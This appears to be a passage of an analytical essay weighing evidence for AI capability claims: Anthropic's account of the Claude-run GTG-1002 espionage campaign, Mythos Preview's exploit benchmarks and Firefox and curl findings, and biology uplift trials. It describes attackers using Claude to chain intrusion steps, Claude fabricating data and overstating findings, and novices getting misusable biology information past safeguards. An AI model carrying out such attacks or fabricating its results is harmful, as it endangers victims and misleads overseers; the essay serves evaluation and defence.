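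Indicators would have been much less useful for testing the claim about autonomy, because they don't show whether a person or Claude chose each step. To check that, an outsider would need records of the Claude sessions, including what people typed and when. File fingerprints might also have caused false alarms, because honest security testers use the same open-source tools.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those organisations defend themselves, but everyone else still has to take Anthropic's word. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators for another group that it linked to China and believed was using language models. Volexity said that no single clue could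 prove the use of AI, and that it had relied on a combination of clues, including the attackers' "nonsensical decisions".

Anthropic wrote that its figure of 80 to 90 per cent came from the campaign's tempo, request volumes and activity patterns, but it published no calculation. The share depends heavily on what is counted. Claude accounted for between 86 and 99 per cent of the working time in Anthropic's two examples, but people made all the decisions that Anthropic called critical. Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part and was "human intensive", so including that work would lower Claude's share. The short post also widened the claim, from 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign".

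Anthropic also had to correct its evidence about speed. The first version of the post described "thousands of requests per second". A day later Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is perhaps a thousand times slower. Even the corrected speed is good evidence of automation, because nobody types several requests a second. But an ordinary script can send requests that fast, so speed alone can't show how many of the choices came from Claude and how many from the framework that people had written. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cyber defence agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but similarly complained that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, or how often people had to intervene.

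*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025) quoted Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted the claim because it didn't match his own experience. He refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can" when other users got flattery, refusals and hallucinations. Ars Technica also asked whether the attackers would have broken into more organisations without AI. It reported that many researchers compared the advance to older hacking toolkits such as Metasploit, which were useful but did not make attacks much more severe.

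The coverage supports the sceptics' complaint about the press. CyberScoop's otherwise careful article began by reporting that Anthropic had described breaches of at least 30 organisations, when that was the number of targets. Mike Bell, the founder of Suzu Labs, was sceptical in his SC Media column, *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, but he still repeated the mistaken speed, which was far too high, when he asked how the attackers had paid for so many requests.

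### What can be said in reply

Anthropic volunteered facts that an advertiser would probably have left out. It wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also disclosed that most of the attacks had failed. Both admissions appear in the report's opening summary. They make Anthropic look more honest, but they don't show that its autonomy figure is right.

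The small number of breaches doesn't contradict the 90 per cent figure either, because a machine can do that share of the work on an attack that fails. A few breaches might even be a good result for the attackers. Klein thought the work would otherwise have taken about ten people, and a spy agency may be happy to get into a few well-chosen organisations with far fewer staff. Nobody has published a comparison with what human hackers would have achieved against the same targets.

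The objection about known tools is strong against Anthropic's description of the campaign as "highly sophisticated" but weaker against the company's main claim, that an AI model had operated the tools. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial and not scary" but that AI directing so much of the operation itself was scary. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen. She doubted the 90 per cent figure and called the operation "a hybrid model", in which AI carried out the steps and people supervised the critical decisions. Klein gave CyberScoop a similar description, saying the attack was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

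Tentler's argument is the weakest of the objections, because other people had already got models to do similar things. Earlier in 2025, an AI tool from the start-up XBOW had topped the leaderboard at HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reporting flaws. Researchers at NYU had automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT. Attackers can also tolerate more failures than professional testers, since they can throw away the invented results and keep the few that work.

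### Whether later reports gave more detail

Anthropic did publish more about GTG-1002 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which compared 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. It sorted their activity using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many, but GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 because of how it used Claude to link the techniques together. These details help defenders understand the attack, but they don't let outsiders recalculate Claude's share of the work. The comparison also suggests that GTG-1002 was unusual, since only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

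MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the catalogue, has since added the campaign to it. Every technique in the entry has the same single reference, and the descriptions closely follow Anthropic's, so the entry isn't independent confirmation.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, was much more useful to defenders. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It names the malware used by a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, and it has sections on indicators of compromise and attackers' network addresses. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, it also includes snippets of malicious code and of the attackers' prompts. In July, Microsoft had described the same way of attacking hotel Wi-Fi guests, so readers can compare part of the Russian case with another company's account.

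Anthropic disclosed less about how it measured autonomy. It wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" when criminals copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens in about 34 hours, but it did not explain how it knew. It also cautioned that its cases were not typical misuse. Some coverage repeated the mistake of 2025. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* stated that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count included targets of planning and reconnaissance.

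### Schneier and Newport on Mythos

By June 2026 the argument had moved on to Mythos Preview. Schneier fairly complained that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'" about its findings. But in the same post he called the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "just not true". A reader, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier couldn't say that yet without the unreleased data. Drake had a point, because public data too poor to confirm the belief would also be too poor to refute it.

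Schneier had become more sceptical since the previous autumn, when he quoted Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 at length in *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025) without adding any comment.

Newport argued that Mythos's skills were not new. GPT-4 had exploited 87 per cent of the known flaws that researchers gave it in a 2024 test, and Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days. This usefully corrects the impression that the ability appeared overnight, but it is little evidence of how much better Mythos was. Newport then suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of tests. His evidence included cheap models finding the same flaws, but a reader pointed out that he had counted one experiment, by the security firm AISLE, as two. He should have applied the scrutiny he wanted for companies' claims to the sceptics' claims too.

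### Not proved and disproved

A company's motive to exaggerate makes its claim weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the claim evidence for the opposite. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that hackers have run a mostly autonomous campaign, and a company then announces one. If the company would make that announcement 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 10 per cent of the time when it was false, the reader's estimate should rise to 79 per cent. If the company wants attention so much that it would make a false announcement 45 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 46 per cent. The estimate should stay at 30 per cent if the company would make the announcement equally often either way, and fall only if the company is more likely to make it when it is false.

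Sceptics can have motives too. LeCun worked for Meta, which released open models and stood to lose from the regulation he was warning about. Neither that interest nor Anthropic's interest in sales proves a claim false.

Bell listed the evidence he hoped would corroborate the 2025 report, such as technical indicators and statements from victims, and wrote that its absence "doesn't invalidate the claims". Most of the claims are unproved, and only one is known to be false.

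| Anthropic's claim | Status | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 organisations | Not publicly proved | Published indicators that match other organisations' records |
| It broke into a handful of them | Not publicly proved | Statements from the victims |
| The Chinese state sponsored it | Not publicly proved | Another investigator's analysis of the same servers |
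| Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work | Not publicly proved | A stated way of counting, and session records that an outsider can audit |
| Claude made thousands of requests per second | False | Already settled by Anthropic's correction |

Some unproved claims have more support than others. As evidence of a link to China, Klein cited overlaps with the servers and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and a choice of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. This schedule may suggest which country the hackers worked in, but it is weaker evidence of who employed them. The overlaps are better evidence, but Anthropic has not published details of them.

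Sceptics can also understate what AI can do. In November 2025 Ars Technica wrote that automating a complex chain of tasks with so little human help "remains elusive". Within months, Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. A year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly using autonomous systems of several AI agents, and Britain's NCSC described similar tools that month. None of this proves that GTG-1002's campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, but a company that had relied on the sceptics' view would have been badly prepared. Heelan was right about Clinton's failed claim of 2024, but anyone who concluded from that example that language models would not soon find complex vulnerabilities was wrong within two years.

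## How large was the hacking jump of April 2026?

In April, Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Outside evidence now supports the claim about exploiting flaws. The claim about finding them is still open, because most organisations that tried the new model also searched much harder than before.

### Tests of exploit development

AISI ran the most independent tests. On its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. AISI called this continued improvement and saw a bigger advance on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that nobody was defending. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

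Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary IT systems there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery. AISI reports that a newer version of the model, which it received later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

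Ten attempts are too few to tell two strong models apart. If both had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their scores would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Two larger benchmarks, both published in May 2026, give a clearer comparison.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with V8's normal defences on. For each flaw, the model received the patch and had 300 turns to build an exploit, with each turn consisting of one step of thinking and one action. The benchmark gives credit for 16 separate achievements, from running the faulty line of code to making V8 carry out the attacker's own instructions, and a program checks each one. For example, to test whether an exploit can read protected memory, the program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The program rearranges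 the memory between rounds so that a memorised address won't work.

Mythos Preview reached the top achievement on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached it on one, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. No other public model reached it.

Exposure in training doesn't explain at least one of Mythos Preview's exploits, although the flaws were old and it might have learned others that way. Cheng and colleagues quote Seunghyun Lee, who had privately discussed the same plan of attack with the author of an earlier exploit. The two had dismissed it as too complex. Lee wrote that Mythos Preview carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly", although nobody had published anything about the technique.

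*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on many more flaws (898) and found a smaller lead over GPT-5.5. Each model was given an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into a working exploit, with standard defences turned off. The table shows how many flaws each model exploited.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520 flaws) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
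|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

This is a tenfold increase over Anthropic's previous best model and an increase of about 30 per cent over GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The time limit may have lowered Mythos Preview's score. It used an average of 102 of the 120 minutes per task, compared with 70 for GPT-5.5, so it probably ran out of time more often. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of hours because a time limit puts a model at a disadvantage if its provider runs it slowly. The defences may also explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that success rates fell substantially when they turned defences on, and Mythos Preview's lead was largest in ExploitBench, where the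 defences were always on.

Neither benchmark is fully independent of Anthropic. Outside researchers designed both, but Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on them. Lee and Brumley checked the Mythos Preview transcripts but published only those of the public models. Staff from OpenAI and Google, as well as Anthropic, co-authored ExploitGym, so the test is unlikely to favour one company.

Another result looks more like steady progress. Anthropic tested its own models on 12 recent thefts from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75 per cent more than the next model. That is less than double, and Cheng and colleagues write that the total has followed a trend of doubling every 0.7 months across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. The result is weak evidence for or against a jump, because with 12 contracts, one or two that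 hold a lot of money can decide it.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about exploits, into a single index. An average of the raw scores would not work, because some tests are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI's indexes use a statistical model from the design of school exams, called item response theory. It gives each AI model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and assumes that

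expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

Suppose two models have abilities of 4 and 5, and a is 1. On an easy test with a difficulty of 0, the formula predicts scores of 98.2 and 99.3 per cent, which look like a tie. On a harder test with a difficulty of 4.5, it predicts 38 and 62 per cent. The same gap in ability is much easier to see on the harder test.

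Epoch AI plotted each model's ability against its release date and drew a straight line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, so the old trend would have reached its level around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is ahead of the trend, so its release was a capability jump in exploit development.

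It is clearer that a jump happened than how large it was, because building the index takes judgement. For example, the ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws allow a full exploit with defences off, so Epoch AI treated 65 per cent as a perfect score. Any ceiling of 50 per cent or more gives a similar result.

The choice of tests probably matters more. Anthropic uses a similar index for general ability, and it said in the system card that its greatest uncertainty about that index was the choice of benchmarks. Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the hacking index comes from four tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the smart contract test and AISI's ranges. Anthropic ran its own model on the first three. AISI ran the fourth and also saw a large improvement, so Anthropic's involvement probably didn't produce the jump.

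### Why early comparisons misled

The comparisons that put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview used an early version of Mythos Preview or nearly saturated tests. According to Epoch AI, the version Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners on 7 April was much stronger than the early one. AISI also got a better result from the newer version, which reached 6 of 10 on The Last Ones, while the version it tested first had tied with GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10.

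Some tests had become too easy to measure the limits of the newest models. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges it was given from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, in all ten trials. AISI had a similar problem when it tried to measure the longest task that a model could handle, because both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had gone beyond what its tasks could measure. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under that limit, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit.

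Anthropic had the same difficulty when it announced Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues admit that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough at the time to capture what the model could do, so nobody could properly measure the jump Anthropic was claiming. Sceptics who saw the tied scores in April had good reason to doubt the claim, but they no longer had that reason by June.

### More flaws found, but more money spent

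No benchmark yet measures how well models find flaws as well as ExploitBench measures how well they exploit them. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code. The closest is a private Anthropic test that also covers exploitation. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7 per cent of the time on that test. Most of the remaining evidence is counts of flaws that people found in real software.

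Epoch AI found that the number of CVEs rated high or critical at 21 prominent organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May.

But spending on searches also rose, because Anthropic was giving its Glasswing partners free use of the model and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort. If a company finds ten flaws a month with an old model and then pays for four times as many searches, it might find 36 a month with the same model. We can't tell from the CVE figures whether the model improved or companies searched more, and probably both happened.

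The partners were impressed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, wrote that AI models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was also using models from OpenAI. Amazon's cloud division found Mythos Preview better than earlier models. Epoch AI points out that these organisations had received free use of the model, so they were not neutral judges.

### Mozilla's 271 fixes

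Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the most detailed account of any partner. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that work with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and later work with an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Based on those numbers, the new model seems about twelve times as good at finding flaws.

However, Mozilla had also changed its method between the two releases. Anthropic reported the first flaws to Mozilla in February. Mozilla then built its own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and lets it run tests. The harness ran many copies of a model in parallel, each on a different file, and threw out any suspected flaw that the model couldn't reproduce. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the improvement to both better models and the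 better harness.

Mozilla had first tried the harness with Opus 4.6 and found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws, but it didn't publish how many or what either search cost. So readers can't tell how many of the 271 flaws Opus 4.6 would have found in the same harness for the same money.

The rise began before Mozilla had the new model. Firefox usually received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, then 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April fixes covered the 271 announced flaws and 41 that outsiders reported. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for roughly 300 of the April fixes. Other sources accounted for more than 100, which is still several times the usual monthly total in 2025.

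Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It based these ratings on how the browser crashed, usually without building an exploit to check. An attacker would normally need several flaws to take over Firefox, because each layer of the browser limits the damage from a flaw in another. The logs contained many failed attempts to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that Mozilla had already closed with a design change.

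Mozilla did not think the model had found a new kind of flaw. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an "elite human researcher" could have found any of the bugs. But few companies can hire enough such researchers to find 271 flaws for a single release, so the model's speed still matters to defenders.

### What AISLE showed the small models

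Sceptics often cite an experiment by AISLE, a security firm that sells a competing AI system for finding flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the firm gave small, cheap models the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models it tried found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one).

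AISLE gave the models a great deal of help. It gave them only the function that contained the flaw and explained that the function handled data from the network, including a length value that the sender controlled. Mythos Preview had to find the function among thousands of others. Fort states clearly that the experiment did not test searching a whole codebase, but many people who cited it left that out.

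Some critics of the experiment also exaggerate. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no*, claims that the models also received a description of the vulnerability to look for. According to Fort, the first FreeBSD prompt pointed to the right place and gave useful context, but did not name the flaw. AISLE gave further details only in later questions about how to exploit the flaw.

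A follow-up test, suggested by a reader, exposed a bigger weakness. AISLE ran six of the models three times each on the patched FreeBSD function, which no longer had the flaw. Only one model recognised in every run that the code was safe. Four reported a flaw in most or all of their runs.

False alarms like these would make a large search useless. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions had a serious flaw, a model that caught all ten but also flagged half of the sound functions would produce 5,005 reports, and only about one in 500 would be real. Fort argues that a good system around the model can filter out the false alarms, and AISLE's record suggests that it can. But then the comparison is between Anthropic's whole system and AISLE's, which includes much more than a cheap model.

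AISLE later made that comparison itself. Fort claims in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's system matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. Each company had three public CVEs in FreeBSD over the period he compared. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic, AISLE was credited with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

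The software's maintainers confirmed these finds, which show that good flaw-finding did not begin with Mythos Preview. They don't show that the two systems are equally good, because nobody knows how much time or money each company spent on each program. Anthropic's comparison is equally hard to interpret for the same reason. Fort concedes that Anthropic may not have looked everywhere in OpenSSL, and that both companies may have unpublished finds.

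### What Mythos Preview found in curl

The best-known disappointing result was for curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, expected a long list of flaws when somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code for him in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that his team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives because they described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation, and one was "just a bug". (Some summaries, including Epoch AI's, give four false positives.) The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

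Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was any more advanced at finding flaws than earlier tools. But AISLE's system and two other AI scanners had already searched curl over the previous eight to ten months, leading to between 200 and 300 fixes, a dozen or more of them for published vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that there were more flaws, and easier ones, for the first tools to find. He also noted that curl was only one codebase and that the model might do better on others.

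Epoch AI suggested that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Later discoveries make it doubtful that curl had so few vulnerabilities left. The release planned for 14 October fixed 22, and Stenberg rated one of them high severity, the first since 2023. By mid-November his team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Some of these were confirmed before the May scan, and new code may have introduced others, but many were probably in the code when Mythos Preview examined it. Either the model couldn't find them or one scan was too small to reach them. Stenberg didn't report how much computing the scan used, so readers can't tell which.

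In November, OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that checks open-source code, sent curl a much longer list of 45 reported vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) accepted five of them, or 11 per cent. Another 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, because the suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about. So 91 per cent of the reports described real bugs, but most overstated the bug's importance. Stenberg's team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the share he accepted.

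Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the scanner uses, so these results can't be counted as evidence against Mythos Preview. They are still relevant to Epoch AI's suggestion that Mythos's practical advantage is fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The May scan gave mixed support for this. Nearly all the ordinary bugs it reported were real, but four of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities were not vulnerabilities.

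### How later models compare

Claude Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On a test by the security firm Irregular, in which a model must carry out a whole attack, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's private test of finding and exploiting flaws, Mythos 5 caused a crash 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than Mythos Preview.

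AISI's Zero Energy test showed that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably break into a better-defended network than The Last Ones. The ranges differ too much to measure the exact gap between the models, but Mythos Preview's level of ability is probably no longer exceptional. This fits the seven-month estimate, since the old trend alone would have reached that level by about November.

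### What a fixed budget would settle

Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was a leap in developing exploits. The company's claim of a similar leap in finding flaws is still unproved. The model was clearly very good at finding them, but earlier models were good at it too, and nobody has published a fair comparison.

Mozilla would be well placed to compare Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because it describes swapping one model for another in its harness as trivial. It could run each model separately on the Firefox code from just before the 271 fixes, with the same harness and a budget of, say, $100,000 each. Both models existed before Mozilla published the fixes, so neither could have learned the answers in training. Engineers would judge the reports without knowing which model had written them, then count the serious flaws and the false alarms.

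The count would have to include flaws that only Opus 4.6 found. Checking how many of the 271 flaws it could find would be unfair, because Mythos Preview found all of them. Mozilla should also repeat the test with smaller and larger budgets, since a cheaper model gets more attempts for the same money and might find more flaws when the budget is small.

Mythos Preview found 270 serious flaws. If Opus 4.6 found 230 on the same budget, most of April's rise would have come from the harness and the spending. A count of only 60 would mean that Anthropic was right about both skills.

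## Does a higher biology score mean more danger?

A hacking test can check whether a model takes control of a real program, but a biology test usually checks only answers, because nobody would let a volunteer make a dangerous pathogen to see whether a model helps. Developers therefore have to judge from indirect evidence when a model has become dangerous. In 2025, two developers announced that their models might have reached that point.

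### Danger that nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The level is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background get and use biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic didn't say Opus 4 was such a model. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

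OpenAI made a similar announcement in July about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs by itself. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the rating for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. But the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High level. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5.

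A company that can't rule out a danger may still think it unlikely. Suppose it puts the chance that its model could help a novice make a weapon at 20 per cent. It would be right to add safeguards because so many lives are at stake, even though the model is probably not that dangerous. A headline saying that Anthropic had built a model that helps people make bioweapons would therefore have been hype, because Anthropic was less certain than that. The lack of demonstrated danger didn't make the safeguards pointless either.

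Neither company claimed a jump in capability. OpenAI said that each recent model had improved only slightly, but that several small improvements together could take a model over the threshold.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was still treating its models as High, including all three GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic has become more definite since its statement of May 2025. On 1 September 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. These are still judgements about what the model could do, which nobody has demonstrated in a laboratory.

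### The 2.53-fold figure

Part of Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4 came from an uplift trial. Some participants used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and others used only the internet. Anthropic reported that the group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group.

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI found the figure hard to interpret. The internet group's baseline was 25 per cent, so 2.53 times that is about 63 per cent. Anthropic had set the level for "significant additional risk" at five times the baseline, which would be 125 per cent. If scores on the test stop at 100 per cent, no model could have reached that level. The system card didn't give the range of possible scores, the marking scheme or the reason for choosing five.

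Anthropic may have had good reason to hide the marking scheme, since it could show readers what a workable plan contains. But the range of possible scores would not help anyone make a weapon. (STREAM, a proposed reporting standard for such tests, asks developers for details of this kind.)

Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards, because the evidence made the danger plausible. Anthropic had also published more than its rivals. It reported ten biology tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published any.

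### Scores above the experts

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological disasters. Its 322 questions are about solving practical problems in virology experiments, and many of the answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the experts, according to a co-author of the Active Site trial (described below) writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

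Ho and Berg considered this test much more informative than two other common ones, both largely saturated. In some questions on one of those, the model has to find an artificial error inserted into a published laboratory method, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

They also pointed out that low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory problems probably won't help anyone solve them, but a high score could mean either that the model is a useful assistant or that it is only good at tests.

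Whether models beat experts also depends on the test, so a headline depends on which result its writer picks. In OpenAI's results for ChatGPT agent, even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human on multiple-choice virology questions, but every model scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory methods.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest trial of its kind to test whether good answers lead to good laboratory work. Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people at most. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one of these studies, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

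*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants in both groups worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless, and the scientists who marked the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

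The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

The AI group did slightly better on most of the smaller measures. With AI, 69 per cent of participants succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55 per cent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps follow one another and a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead.

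Participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so chance could have changed the result. If three more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 9.1 per cent, more than a third higher than the internet group's.

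The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more completions, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

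The researchers also used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks. It estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This method makes better use of the data, but they chose it after seeing the results, which gave them more room to pick a method that produced a flattering result. Both calculations suggest that mid-2025 models did not make novices, say, five times as likely to succeed, but a modest benefit is quite possible.

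The trial could also have understated or exaggerated the danger. Real attackers might have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and better skills with AI. Two in five people in the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. But the participants received a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks, and never had to put the whole process together.

### What forecasters had expected

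Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters were biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
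| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, though there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Their error is a reason to be cautious about expert opinion on uplift, which developers often rely on when they have no trial results.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after they learned the results. Most of those who answered again kept or lowered their estimate.

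### Large uplift on a computer

A trial published the same month found a large benefit, but it took place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity questions and problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had also attempted four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

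Zhang and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting information that someone could misuse, despite the developers' safeguards.

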